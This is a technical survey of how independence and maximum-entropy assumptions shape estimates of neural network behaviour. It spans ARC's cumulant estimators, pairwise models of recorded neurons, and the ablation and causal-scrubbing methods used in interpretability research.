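| Two different units, c = 1/16 | 0.0156 | 0.0159 | 0.0159 |
| One unit with itself, c = 1 | 0.250 | 0.330 | 0.341 |

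Keeping only the first term makes the covariance 2% too low but the variance 27% too low, however wide the network is. The next layer sums 256 such variances with positive weights, so their errors accumulate.

Wu and colleagues tested how much this matters by removing their two adjustments for repeated units. One calculates terms with repeated units more exactly. The other, used when the highest cumulant order is odd, tracks one extra number, the sum of the next-order cumulants in which units appear in pairs. Without these adjustments, the error stopped shrinking as the networks got wider, and the method no longer matched random sampling.

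### Cumulants against random sampling

The main experiment used random ReLU networks with 2 to 12 hidden layers (the layers between input and output) and widths from 4 to 256. Wu and colleagues tracked cumulants up to order K, for K from 1 to 4, and compared the estimated average outputs with averages over about 17 billion random inputs.

Their theory predicts that the mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/nᴷ. The typical error is the square root of the mean squared error, so for K = 2 it falls in proportion to 1/n. The measured errors closely matched the theory in wide networks, but in narrow ones raising K sometimes made the estimates worse.

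Sampling can also reach any accuracy with enough inputs, so the useful comparison is at equal computation. At width 256, the most efficient versions of the method compared with sampling as follows:

| Hidden layers | Mean squared error compared with sampling |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 1,000 times lower |
| 4 | About 10 to 100 times lower |
| 8 | Higher once K reaches 4 |

Added depth raises the error most at higher orders. Wu and colleagues conjecture that for L hidden layers of width n, the mean squared error is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ. Going from 2 to 8 hidden layers would then multiply this bound by 4 for K = 1 but by 256 for K = 4. Widening the network would offset the increase. They also proved that at any fixed depth, if the required error is small enough, the best version needs only about 1/n as much computation as sampling. The proof covers polynomial nonlinear functions, so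 it doesn't strictly apply to ReLU.

These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but the method often takes longer to run than sampling because nobody has seriously optimized the code. Quasi-Monte Carlo, which spreads its inputs evenly instead of choosing them at random, reduced the error of sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10.

The method did especially well on rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a function that outputs 1 if the unit's sum exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability that the sum exceeds 3. Calculating third-order cumulants takes as much computation as drawing about 5,700 random samples. If the true probability is below one in 5,700, sampling that many times has a larger typical error than guessing zero. At about one in 570,000, sampling's typical error is ten times the true probability, while the cumulant method's was under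 30% of it. The cumulant method was more accurate than every alternative they tested until the probability was nearly 10,000 times smaller than one in 5,700.

This success depends on the networks being random. The sums in a wide random network are close to Gaussian far into their tails, and a few low-order cumulants describe most of the remaining difference.

### Independence between inputs

Dunbar and Aaronson instead fixed two inputs, treated the network's weights as random, and worked out when the two outputs are nearly independent. They needed networks that behave like random functions for their version of the no-coincidence conjecture.

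How well the defaults fit depends on the nonlinear function's average over a standard Gaussian. If the average is zero, the correlation between the outputs shrinks exponentially with depth, and otherwise it approaches a positive value. The average is zero for tanh because its negative and positive values balance. ReLU and its smoother relative GELU have nonzero averages, but subtracting ReLU's average of 0.399 from its output makes the average zero.

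For two inputs that start with a correlation of 0.5, their formula gives:

| Layers passed | ReLU | ReLU minus 0.399 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.23 |

ReLU's outputs are never negative, so every input contributes a similar positive amount to the next layer's sums. This shared contribution grows with depth until the network gives nearly the same output for all inputs of the same length.

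The result assumes that neither input is a multiple of the other. For most nonlinear functions, the width also has to grow exponentially with depth for the outputs to become as close to independent as in the theorem. The result doesn't justify setting unmeasured entries of a covariance matrix to zero, because that matrix describes different units over many inputs. When each first-layer unit receives 256 inputs, two of the layer's sums have a correlation of about 1/16, whichever nonlinear function comes next.

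### A contest on deeper networks

*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) introduced a public contest that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) set up to improve on its own methods. Entrants received the weights of random ReLU networks and a fixed computing budget, and had to estimate the average activation of every unit in the last layer. They could use any method, including sampling. The organizers expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely, according to AIcrowd, the competition platform that ran the contest with ARC.

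Phase 1 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge used networks with 32 layers of 256 units each. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that the best methods "tended to be based on variations of sampling".

*A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), a participant's survey of the published entries, reports that one entrant found the Gaussian approximation had about 40 times the mean squared error of plain sampling. Nearly all of the error came from the means. Combining the true means with the estimated variances gave an error about 50 times smaller than combining the true variances with the estimated means. According to another entrant, an error in the mean passes through each layer without shrinking, so errors accumulate over 32 layers. The benefit of third-order cumulants fell from 46-fold at 4 layers to 1.3-fold at 32.

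The assumption that units are independent also became less accurate with depth. One team found that units close to ReLU's threshold tend to cross it together, and that their correlations grow in later layers. The survey covers only what entrants chose to publish, and the leading entrants had published nothing, so a better method could exist.

Calculation was still useful for correcting samples. Suppose we have calculated the average activations in layer 6. If a random sample's averages in that layer are too high, its final averages are probably off in a related way, and we can adjust for this. One entrant used this technique to cut sampling error by a factor of about 2.4.

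For Phase 2, the organizers changed the networks to 16 layers of 1,024 units to make cumulant methods more competitive. This reduced the ratio of depth to width, L/n, from 1/8 to 1/64, the same as in the four-layer networks where Wu and colleagues beat sampling by a factor of 10 to 100. The organizers still expected depth to be a challenge.

### What the matching sampling principle requires

The result for wide random networks is one case of ARC's matching sampling principle. In the version that ARC endorses, a computation M has fixed parameters θ, such as a network's weights, and takes two inputs, a context c and a random input x. The principle says that every M has an estimator G. For every θ there is also an explanation π, at most a constant factor longer than θ, that enables G to estimate the average of M over x to any tolerance ε. G must meet three conditions:

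- It takes about as long as running M on 1/ε² inputs.
- Its squared error, averaged over random contexts, is at most ε² times the average variance of M's output. This is the error of averaging 1/ε² random samples.
- It is mechanistic.

The context prevents cheating. Without it, the explanation could simply state the answer.

An example shows roughly what "mechanistic" means. Suppose a simple argument puts the average output of a network with n input bits at 0, but the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs we check. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator returns 100/2ⁿ, because without an argument connecting the other inputs to the ones checked, it still estimates their average as 0. This is the presumption of independence applied to inputs instead of units. If the network does always output 1, ARC believes there is a short explanation, but the estimator can't use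 it until someone supplies it.

ARC defends the principle by arguing that every discrepancy sampling can detect comes from either structure or luck. Suppose a logic circuit with 100 input bits should output 1 half the time according to a simple argument, but actually does so 49% of the time. About 10,000 samples would be enough to detect the difference. The cause may be structure, such as several gates sharing inputs, and an explanation can include that fact. Or it may be luck, if only ten bits matter and the circuit happens to output 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation can then identify the ten bits, and the estimator can check the combinations itself. If it has time to check only 512, it will do only slightly better than sampling, which is why ARC claims only that the estimator can match sampling.

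ARC has confirmed the principle for several problems with random parameters, which *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) treats together. One problem is to estimate the chance that a random direction lies on the positive side of every plane in a random set. For two planes, assuming independence gives 1/4. The exact chance is 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π), where ρ is the cosine of the angle between the directions the planes face. In 256 dimensions, ρ is usually around 1/16 or −1/16, so the exact chance is about 0.26 or 0.24. ARC's method adds one plane at a time and approximates the result with a simple polynomial after each step.

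These problems have no learned parameters, so the estimator needs no explanation. So they don't test the part of the principle that matters for trained networks.

### What training changes

In a random network, the neglected covariances mostly cancel because the next layer's weights are independent of them. Training can make the weights depend on the covariances, so that they no longer cancel. The effect can be large even if the first layer stays random. Standard results on random matrices show that if we choose the next unit's weights freely but keep the sum of their squares fixed, the unit's variance can be anywhere from about a quarter to about three times the value expected under independence.

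Higher-order dependence is a bigger problem. Suppose that a network has learned to multiply two of its inputs, x₁ and x₂, which are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. A ReLU network can do this closely, because

x₁x₂ = ((x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)²)/4

and a sum of ReLUs can approximate a square. The output also has mean 0 and variance 1. A Gaussian with the same mean and variance exceeds 5 with probability 3 × 10⁻⁷, but the product does so with probability 0.001, more than 3,000 times as often. Its fourth cumulant is 6 no matter how wide the network is, whereas in a random network the fourth cumulants shrink with width.

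ARC's first serious attempt to handle trained parameters used a network with one very wide hidden layer, where only the weights after that layer are trained. ARC doesn't expect cumulant propagation to work here, because for some choices of those weights the largest cumulants aren't the low-order ones. Instead, ARC approximates the output, before its final nonlinear function, with a polynomial in the inputs. ARC's explanation of the network lists the polynomial's coefficients, which ARC believes an algorithm could learn alongside training. The output's cumulants are infinite sums built from these coefficients. As of November 2025, ARC could approximate the sums by brute force if the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input, but had no complete solution for more moderate sizes.

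Wu and colleagues found a related limit when they used their estimates to train a network with 8 units per layer to imitate a random one with 16. They adjusted the weights to reduce a calculated error instead of the error on sampled inputs. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest that the estimates may get worse once the network is no longer random.

For fully trained networks, the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) proposes giving the estimator advice about which higher-order cumulants to track and updating that advice at every step of training. One version of the advice describes a more structured weight distribution, from which the trained weights look like a typical random draw. ARC doesn't think this works quite as stated. For example, a network might first scramble its own weights with a function that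 is easy to compute but hard to reverse, and the structure that matters might be visible only in the result.

Even very small trained networks are hard to explain fully. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) presents a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The largest one that ARC more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. Researchers put substantial effort into the next one, which has 432 parameters, but did not fully understand it.

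### Real inputs and extreme activations

A language model's inputs don't come from a known formula, so an estimator also has to learn their distribution from examples. Michael Winer of the Alignment Research Center gives a simple case where a default helps. Suppose we know that an input is Gaussian, and we know its variance but not its mean. We can estimate the mean from samples and then calculate the average output, instead of averaging the outputs on those samples.

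If the input is Gaussian with a true mean of 0 and variance of 1, the calculation estimates how often it exceeds 3 with a mean squared error about 69 times smaller than counting does. If the input isn't Gaussian, the calculation has an error that more samples won't remove, while counting still approaches the right answer.

Some activations in language models are very far from Gaussian. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a very small number of activations that can be 100,000 times larger than others. They appear in a few fixed units and only at certain tokens, such as the first in a text, and their values hardly depend on the rest of the input.

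Rare, very large activations can make a default inaccurate. Suppose a unit's activation follows a standard Gaussian on 999 of every 1,000 tokens and equals 1,000 on the other token. Its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is about 32. If we had measured only the mean and variance, maximum entropy would choose a Gaussian with those values. That Gaussian is above 3 for about 47% of tokens, but the unit is above 3 for only 0.2%. The Gaussian also gives a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁶ for activations above 500, while the true rate is one in 1,000. Treating the rare tokens separately would fix most of the problem, but we would have to identify them first.

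### Rare outputs of small language models

Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tested a presumption of independence on trained language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2025). They used small transformers with one, two or four layers and asked how often a particular token would be the model's top choice for the next token, given inputs from specified distributions. The true probabilities ranged from about 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times, so plain sampling would usually find no input that made the target token the top choice.

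Their method, quadratic logit decomposition, starts from the model's last internal activations, which directly determine the scores of all the possible next tokens. It has four steps:

1. Record these activations on n random inputs and rescale them so that they are uncorrelated and have variance 1.
2. Choose a direction that pushes the model towards the target token.
3. Split each recorded activation vector into its part along this direction and the remainder.
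4. Presume that the two parts are independent, combine every first part with every remainder, and count how many of the n² combinations produce the target token.

With 65,536 inputs there are about 4.3 billion combinations. Suppose the target token appears when the sum of two independent standard Gaussians exceeds 7, which has a probability of 3.7 × 10⁻⁷. We would expect 0.02 examples among the original inputs but about 1,600 among the combinations. The program can sort the first parts and look up which ones work with each remainder, so it doesn't have to try every combination.

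The rescaling in the first step makes the two parts uncorrelated, but they can still be dependent. If both tend to be extreme on the same inputs, as under the Gumbel copula, mixing parts from different inputs breaks up these extreme pairs, so the estimate will be too low.

Wu and Hilton compared quadratic logit decomposition with importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the target token and then corrects for oversampling them. Both did better than plain sampling, and importance sampling did best. But importance sampling has to find inputs that produce the target token, which may be infeasible if a model responds only to a secret password. Quadratic logit decomposition can give a nonzero estimate without finding any such input, but only if the parts that together produce the target token turn up separately on ordinary inputs.

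## Do pairwise correlations fix the rest in living neurons?

Neuroscientists have tested maximum entropy more directly than anyone has with artificial networks. They record many neurons at once, but fit a maximum entropy model only to how often each neuron fires and how often each pair fires together. Those rates determine all the higher-order relations in the model, and the researchers compare the firing patterns it predicts with the ones they recorded.

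Neurons communicate through brief electrical pulses called spikes. If we divide a recording into short time bins, each neuron is either on (at least one spike) or off in each bin, so the maximum-entropy model that matches the measured firing rates and pairwise correlations is the Ising model. For ten neurons, these measurements determine all 10 + 45 = 55 of the model's parameters. The neurons can produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns, and an hour of recording in 20-millisecond bins gives 180,000 observations, enough to check all but the rare patterns. The review *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* (2024) points out that nothing is left to adjust after the fit, so every other statistic the model gives is a prediction.

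### Ten cells from a salamander's eye

The best-known test, from 2006, is by Schneidman, Berry and colleagues, in *Weak pairwise correlations imply strongly correlated network states in a neural population*. They recorded 40 cells in a salamander's retina while showing it films of natural scenes. The correlations were weak, with 90% of them between −0.02 and 0.1, so for most pairs independence was accurate to within a few percent. For larger groups it failed badly:

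| Event | How often it happened | Prediction under independence |
|---|---|---|
| Ten of the 40 cells fire in the same bin | Several times a minute | Once in three weeks |
| A particular pattern with five of ten cells firing | Once a minute | Once in three years |
| A particular pattern with two of ten cells firing | Three times in an hour | Once every three seconds |

Weak correlations can add up like this when most of them are positive. If every pair among 40 cells had a correlation of 0.03, the variance of the number of cells firing would be about 2.2 times its value under independence (1 + 39 × 0.03). But in a random artificial network, the correlations have random signs and mostly cancel.

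The pairwise model did far better, predicting the rates of common patterns to within 10%. To measure its overall success, let S₁ be the entropy if the cells were independent, S₂ the entropy of the pairwise model, and S the true entropy. S₁ − S measures all the correlations, of every order, and S₁ − S₂ is the part that pairs account for. In groups of ten cells, pairs accounted for about 90% of the total. For neurons from the cortex (the brain's outer layer) grown in a dish, the figure was over 95%.

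Schneidman and colleagues also tried a common-cause default, which treats the cells as independent at each moment of the film. This model needs about 10,000 parameters for ten cells, one for each cell at each moment, but it captured less of the correlation than the pairwise model in 232 of 250 groups.

### Was the success guaranteed?

Roudi, Nirenberg and Latham (2008), in *Pairwise maximum entropy models for studying large biological systems*, objected that pairwise models almost always succeed in small enough groups. They measured the share of the correlation that the pairwise model misses:

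Δ = (S₂ − S)/(S₁ − S)

The 90% result corresponds to Δ = 0.1. Suppose there are N cells with an average firing rate of ν, and each time bin has length δt. The average number of spikes per bin is then Nνδt. If this is much less than 1,

Δ ≈ g(N − 2)νδt

where g depends on the correlations among pairs and triples but not on N. Δ is therefore small in small groups almost regardless of the true distribution.

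This happens because spikes are rare. For the ten-cell groups in the retina, Roudi and colleagues put Nνδt, the group's average number of spikes per time bin, at about 0.35. If the cells were independent, two or more would fire in about 5% of bins, and three or more in only about 0.5%. The pairwise measurements largely determine how often two cells fire together, and larger coincidences are too rare to contribute much to Δ.

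A good fit in this regime provides almost no information about larger groups. The behaviour can change once N passes 1/(νδt), which is about 29 cells here. Extending the straight line from Δ = 0.1 at ten cells would give 0.48 at 40, but the formula no longer applies there, so the true figure could be much higher or lower. Schneidman and colleagues had extrapolated their results to about 200 cells, where the correlations would remove all the entropy. They knew that the cells couldn't literally freeze into one pattern, but took this as a sign of very strong order. Roudi and colleagues replied that the extrapolation is essentially meaningless, because it implies that total entropy falls as cells are added, which is impossible.

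Shorter time bins reduce νδt, which makes the pairwise model look better. But they also make neighbouring bins more strongly correlated, and the model treats bins as independent. In one study of cortical cells, the model missed less than 10% of the correlation within a typical bin but described the sequence of bins poorly.

The objection is weaker if each cell interacts only with its immediate neighbours. The number of neighbours then replaces N in the condition, so adding more cells doesn't make the approximation worse. Roudi and colleagues thought the results of one primate retina study might extrapolate to larger populations for this reason.

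### Larger groups and other parts of the brain

*Searching for collective behavior in a network of real neurons* (2013) reports on groups of up to 120 cells in the salamander retina. In groups of about 40 or more, matching firing rates and pairwise correlations wasn't enough, and the model also had to match the distribution of how many cells fire together.

At 40 cells, the pairwise model's error in the probability that every cell is silent was only a few percent. But even a 1% error is significant, because all the cells are silent in about half of the time bins and the data therefore determine this probability very precisely. For 120 cells, also matching the distribution of the number of active cells adds only about 120 parameters to the pairwise model's 7,260.

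With this addition, the model's errors for triples of cells were small, though about three times the measurement error. The model also used the other cells' activity, but not the film, to predict when a cell would fire. For the average cell, the predicted firing rate over time had a correlation of about 0.8 with the actual rate. These groups are well beyond the crossover, so the model's success was no longer guaranteed.

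Results from the cortex are mixed. *Higher Order Correlations within Cortical Layers Dominate Functional Connectivity in Microcolumns* (2013) describes the cortex as harder to model than the retina, with a larger role for higher-order correlations. It adds hidden units to the pairwise model to represent interactions among many cells, and finds that these interactions occur mainly within individual layers. But according to *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons*, a purely pairwise model of 37 cells in the prefrontal cortex predicted three-cell correlations and the number of active cells well.

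The same review describes an experiment in the mouse hippocampus which shows that pairwise statistics alone don't determine whether the model will work. Researchers chose groups of 100 cells from circles with radii from 0.07 to 0.22 millimetres so that all the groups had nearly the same distribution of pairwise correlations. The model predicted most triple correlations to within measurement error in the densest groups, but in the sparsest it was wrong even about how often exactly three of the 100 cells were active.

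One plausible reason is that a sparse group leaves out many of the neighbours that influence its cells. These omitted neighbours could create apparent three-way interactions, as the hidden element did in the earlier four-element example.

### How a shared input misleads the model

Shared inputs are a simple source of higher-order correlations. Suppose three neurons receive a common signal that is on in 10% of bins. When it is on, each neuron fires with probability 1/2, independently of the others, and when it is off, none of them fires. Each neuron then fires in 5% of bins and each pair in 2.5%. A pairwise maximum-entropy model that matches these figures gets the rest wrong:

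| | True value | Pairwise maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| All three fire | 1.25% | 1.96% |
| None fires | 91.25% | 90.5% |
| The third fires, given that the other two do | 50% | 78% |

Once one neuron fires, the signal must be on, so a second one firing doesn't change the odds that the third will fire. In the pairwise model, each additional active neuron further raises the odds that the others will fire, so the model overestimates how often all three fire together and how rarely they are all silent.

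*An analytically tractable model of neural population activity* (2010) finds a similar pattern in a model of on/off neurons with common inputs. It qualitatively reproduces several features of real recordings, including higher-order correlations and more silence than pairwise maximum entropy predicts. *A simple mechanism for higher-order correlations in integrate-and-fire neurons* (2013) reports strong higher-order correlations in a somewhat more realistic model, in which each neuron accumulates a fluctuating input and fires when the total reaches a threshold. The extra constraint in the retina probably helps because a signal shared by all the cells directly affects how many fire together.

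### Is maximum entropy better than another guess?

Many distributions match the same firing rates and pairwise correlations, so the success of the maximum-entropy model would mean little if most of the others did equally well. *Random versus maximum entropy models of neural population activity* (2016) compared the model with distributions drawn at random from all those that match the firing rates and pairwise correlations of retinal cells. The maximum-entropy model was usually closer to the true distribution. Its advantage grew with the number of cells, and with eight cells it was almost always better. The exceptions tended to be groups of cells with strong correlations.

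This supports maximum entropy as a guess, but it doesn't show that neurons interact only in pairs. *On the sufficiency of pairwise interactions in maximum entropy models* (2015) argues that pairwise models can work for a wide class of strongly coupled networks, biological or not. In simulations of about 20 units that interacted only in threes and fours, pairwise models were typically good approximations when the correlations were weak, and also when the interactions were strong and dense.

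### Thousands of neurons

*Neural subspaces, minimax entropy, and mean-field theory for networks of neurons* (2025) notes that newer recordings contain thousands of neurons but aren't correspondingly longer, so they have too few samples to estimate every pairwise correlation. Researchers therefore fit only some of the correlations. This also tests how well maximum entropy fills in the others, as it has to do for the empty cell between X and Z.

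Carcamo and Lynn (2024), in *Statistical physics of large-scale neural activity with loops*, analysed 45 recordings of about 10,000 neurons each from the visual system of mice. Each recording has about 50 million pairs of neurons but on average only 4,570 time points. They kept about two correlations per neuron, or 0.04% of the total, choosing them one step at a time to reduce the model's entropy as much as possible. These correlations reduced the entropy by 10.9% compared with independent neurons, while a random selection of the same size reduced it by 0.5%.

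In one recording of 10,144 neurons, the model made reasonable predictions of the correlations left out of it, even strong ones, when a single intermediate neuron linked the pair, as Y links X and Z. The predictions became less accurate as the number of intermediate neurons grew. For groups of three neurons, the model was accurate within experimental error when it included all three pairwise correlations, and still accurate when one was missing.

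These results probably overstate how well maximum entropy works as a default for missing data. Carcamo and Lynn could estimate every pair before choosing which ones to keep, but someone with two separate recordings can't choose which pairs are missing. When the pairs were selected at random, they had almost no power to predict triples.

They also compared the same neurons with and without a visual stimulus. The correlations selected in the two conditions shared 12% of their pairs, compared with 0.04% expected by chance. Among the strongest interactions, the overlap was 70–85%. Strong links may therefore be more likely than weak ones to persist when inputs change, although the strength of those links changed.

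Similar work has used even fewer correlations. *Exact minimax entropy models of large-scale neuronal activity* (2024) kept one correlation per neuron for about 1,500 cells in the mouse hippocampus. This accounted for 14% of the independent entropy and predicted the distribution of how many cells fired together. *Minimax entropy* (2025) reports that one correlation per neuron captures 9% of this entropy in larger populations, and that letting the correlations form loops raises this only to 11%.

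### When different recordings give the same model

In the largest and simplest of these studies, *Emergence of criticality in models of real neurons*, Carcamo and Lynn (2026) fitted models to 146 recordings of roughly 1,000 to 10,000 mouse neurons, using only two numbers per recording: the average activity and the total strength of the correlations. These numbers differed widely, but all the fitted models were close to a critical point, where a small change in the parameters causes a large change in collective activity.

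Carcamo and Lynn show that such results don't require the brain to be finely tuned, although neuroscientists have often taken them as evidence that it is. This is because, as the number of neurons grows, maximum entropy maps a large region of possible measurements to a narrow region of parameters near the critical point.

Their formula for large populations also implies strange activity. Suppose 1,000 neurons are each active 5% of the time, with an average correlation of about 0.05. In the maximum-entropy model, about 5% of the neurons are active at once 99.7% of the time, and about 95% are active at once the remaining 0.3%. A shared input that moderately raises and lowers every neuron's rate would produce the same average activity and correlation without these bursts. The authors acknowledge that the model misses many features of neural activity.

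Adding measurements doesn't always reveal the mechanism either. *Maximum entropy models of neuronal populations at and off criticality* (2025) fitted models to the firing rates, pairwise correlations and number of active cells in cultured neurons and a simulated network. The fitted models could usually be used to identify networks whose activity tends to die out, but not to distinguish critical networks from those whose activity tends to grow.

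### From neurons to artificial units

Researchers have begun to fit the same pairwise model to language models. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) converts the features of a sparse autoencoder to on/off values and uses the fitted interactions to infer which features belong together. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) does the same for attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, and counts a head as on when its signal is above its median. It fits the model by using logistic regression to predict each head's state from the states of all the others. Both papers aim to find related units, which doesn't require the pairwise model to predict all the higher-order patterns.

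The objection by Roudi and colleagues also applies to artificial units if νδt is replaced by the probability that a unit is on. If ten sparse features are each on for one token in 1,000, an average of 0.01 are on at a time, so a pairwise model of them will almost certainly look good. If ten heads are split at their medians, an average of five are on, so a good fit would be more informative. Raising the threshold, like shortening the time bin, makes activity rarer and the fit look better.

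The warning about shared inputs also applies to artificial networks, since units in the same layer usually receive input from the same earlier units and many of them apply a threshold. But the 90% figure from the retina doesn't transfer, because it describes on/off patterns in small groups of sparsely firing cells. Describing an artificial unit as on or off discards the size of its activation, which can matter a great deal when a few activations are enormous.

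The fitted interactions also can't be read as the network's weights. *Direct dependencies between neurons explain activity* (2025) shows that a maximum-entropy fit recovers the true interactions exactly when the data come from an Ising model. But interactions in that model are symmetric, while the weights of a typical artificial network carry signals in one direction. Two units can also interact in the fitted model without being connected in the network.

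A clear advantage of artificial networks is the amount of data. In the 100 million tokens that Gurnee and colleagues used, a pattern that occurs once in a million tokens would appear about 100 times. A researcher could therefore repeat the ten-cell test on units that are active often enough to make it informative, and directly measure how much pairwise correlations leave out.

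## How does each default bias interpretability findings?

Even with plenty of data, researchers need a default, because one is already built into the usual experiments for finding out what a part of a network does. In an ablation, researchers replace the activation of a single unit, an attention head or a whole layer with another value while the network runs, and measure how much the output changes.

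The replacement value usually doesn't depend on the current input, so the experiment forces the component to be independent of the rest of the network rather than assuming that it is. Findings become biased when people treat the result as a description of the network in its normal state, where the component may be strongly correlated with others.

### Ablation as an independence assumption

Suppose a unit adds two components, P and N, each with variance 1. P has mean 3, N has mean −3, and their correlation is −0.9, so N mostly cancels P. Their sum has variance 1 + 1 − 1.8 = 0.2, whereas independence would predict 2. There are several ways to ablate N:

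| Replacement for N | Mean of the sum | Variance of the sum | Average squared change in the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Zero (zero ablation) | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| N's mean (mean ablation) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| N's value on a random input (resample ablation) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| The constant that does least damage (optimal ablation) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A random value that is typical for the current P | 0 | 0.2 | 0.38 |

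Resample ablation is the purest form of the presumption of independence because it keeps N's own distribution and sets only N's correlation with everything else to zero. Mean ablation also removes N's variance, and zero ablation gets the mean wrong as well. The method in the last row, which assumes Gaussian variables, keeps N's correlation with P and removes only what N adds to P.

The extra variance can have a large effect on later units. If the variables are Gaussian and the next unit switches on when the sum exceeds 2, it normally switches on about 4 times in a million, but after resample ablation it switches on 8% of the time. A researcher might conclude that N's function is to inhibit that unit, although N was only cancelling P.

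The effects of ablating P and N separately also don't sum to the effect of ablating both, unless P and N are uncorrelated. Replacing either one with its mean causes an average squared change of 1. Replacing both causes a change of only 0.2, because they mostly cancel each other. If their correlation were +0.9, replacing both would cause a change of 3.8.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage from ablating a component. Deletion is the loss of information that the component carried about the input, and only this loss reflects what the component contributed. Spoofing is the harm done by false information in the replacement value, which may point to a different input or contradict what the other components carry.

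They call an ablation total if the replacement is independent of the input, as in zero, mean and resample ablation. All total ablations delete everything the component carried, so any difference in their effects must be due to spoofing. Optimal ablation uses the constant that keeps the network's output closest to the original on average. No total ablation can do better, because the loss from a random replacement is an average over the constants it might take, and that average can't be lower than the loss from the best constant.

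In the table, the mean is the best constant only because the unit adds its inputs and we measured squared changes. In a real network, the best constant can be far from the mean. Li and Janson ablated the attention heads and other layers of GPT-2 small on indirect object identification (IOI), a task in which the model has to complete sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with the right name. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation, which uses the best constant, was 33% of the loss under mean ablation, 18% of the loss under resampling and 11% of the loss under zero ablation. So for a typical component, spoofing caused more than four fifths of the damage from resampling.

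A common alternative is to take the replacement from a matched input, such as the same sentence with different names. This preserves most of the correlations with other components, as in the last row of the table. Of the other methods, optimal ablation ranked the components most similarly to the matched-input method, with a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.83 for resampling and 0.59 for zero ablation. But matched inputs are hard to construct for most behaviours, and the replacement can still contain information about the original sentence.

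### Different ablations find different circuits

Researchers often use ablation to look for a circuit, a small part of the network that is enough to perform some task. They ablate everything outside the proposed circuit and check whether the network still performs the task. This makes thousands of connections independent of the input at once, so the choice of replacement matters even more.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. They then retested the best-known circuit, which other researchers had found by hand for the IOI task. Those researchers had reported that it recovered 87% of the full model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. Miller and colleagues got systematically lower scores with resampling than with mean ablation. When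 they ablated individual connections instead of whole components, the median score was well over 100%.

Scores on individual sentences varied widely around the average, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can therefore match the model on average by overshooting on some sentences and undershooting on others.

Miller and colleagues' clearest example is a tiny transformer, compiled from a known program rather than trained, that calculates what share of the characters so far are x's. One connection carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Resampling replaces this information with an identical copy, so the connection looks unnecessary, whereas zero ablation destroys the information and makes the connection look essential. An earlier study had used the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer and concluded that three automatic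 search methods, all based on resampling, made mistakes. Miller and colleagues found that versions of all three methods scored perfectly when judged against the resampling circuit.

The two circuits differ because resampling finds only what the network needs to tell one input in the set from another, while zero ablation also counts what all the inputs share, so neither circuit is wrong. For the name task, Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation to researchers who want to include the mechanism that makes the network output a name at all, and mean ablation to those who assume that mechanism.

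Li and Janson found that the choice of replacement also affects how small a circuit seems. For circuits with 1,000 connections on the same task, the loss under optimal ablation was 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resampling. Under the other methods, a search found smaller circuits with about 85% less loss than the hand-found circuit, but under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less.

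Li and Janson take this as evidence for their method, since the people who found the circuit by hand had studied the model closely. This is plausible but not conclusive, because some of the circuit's success may come from the fitted constants, which can carry information about the task, though not about a particular sentence.

### Causal scrubbing

An ablation tests whether a component matters. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, from 2022, extends the idea to a complete hypothesis about how a network works. The hypothesis states which components matter and which feature of the input each one represents. The procedure then makes every replacement that should be harmless if the hypothesis is right:

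- If a component supposedly represents a feature, such as whether the first number is greater than 3, it gets its activation from a random input with the same value of that feature.
- If a component supposedly doesn't matter, it gets its activation from any random input.

The replacements continue backwards through the network, so a single run can combine activations from dozens of inputs. Redwood Research describes the result as the maximum-entropy distribution consistent with the hypothesis. Any correlation that isn't part of the hypothesis disappears, and if the network relied on it, performance should fall.

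In one test, a small transformer judged whether a string of parentheses was balanced. A hypothesis about the roles of three attention heads, with details of how two of them worked, recovered 88% of the performance. Adding details about the third head lowered this to 72%. In another test, the standard account of how a two-layer model continues repeated text recovered only 35%. Allowing information to flow along several more paths, which the standard account had wrongly treated as unrelated to the behaviour, raised this to 86%.

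These percentages depend on another independence assumption. For the parenthesis-balancing model, 0% is the loss when the model's answers are randomly shuffled among the inputs, which is resample ablation of the whole model. That loss is high, 4.30, because the shuffled answers are often confidently wrong. The hypothesis that recovered 72% had a loss of 1.22. A model that ignored its input and always gave "balanced" a probability of 26%, the actual frequency, would have a loss of 0.57. If that constant prediction were the 0% baseline, the same hypothesis would score below zero. The 72% figure is therefore misleading, although the hypothesis may still describe much of what the model does, since scrubbing keeps the model's confidence while removing some of its accuracy.

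One of the method's inventors later said of the scores, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." A comment on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* suggests treating the procedure more modestly, as a way to calculate a prediction that the hypothesis makes.

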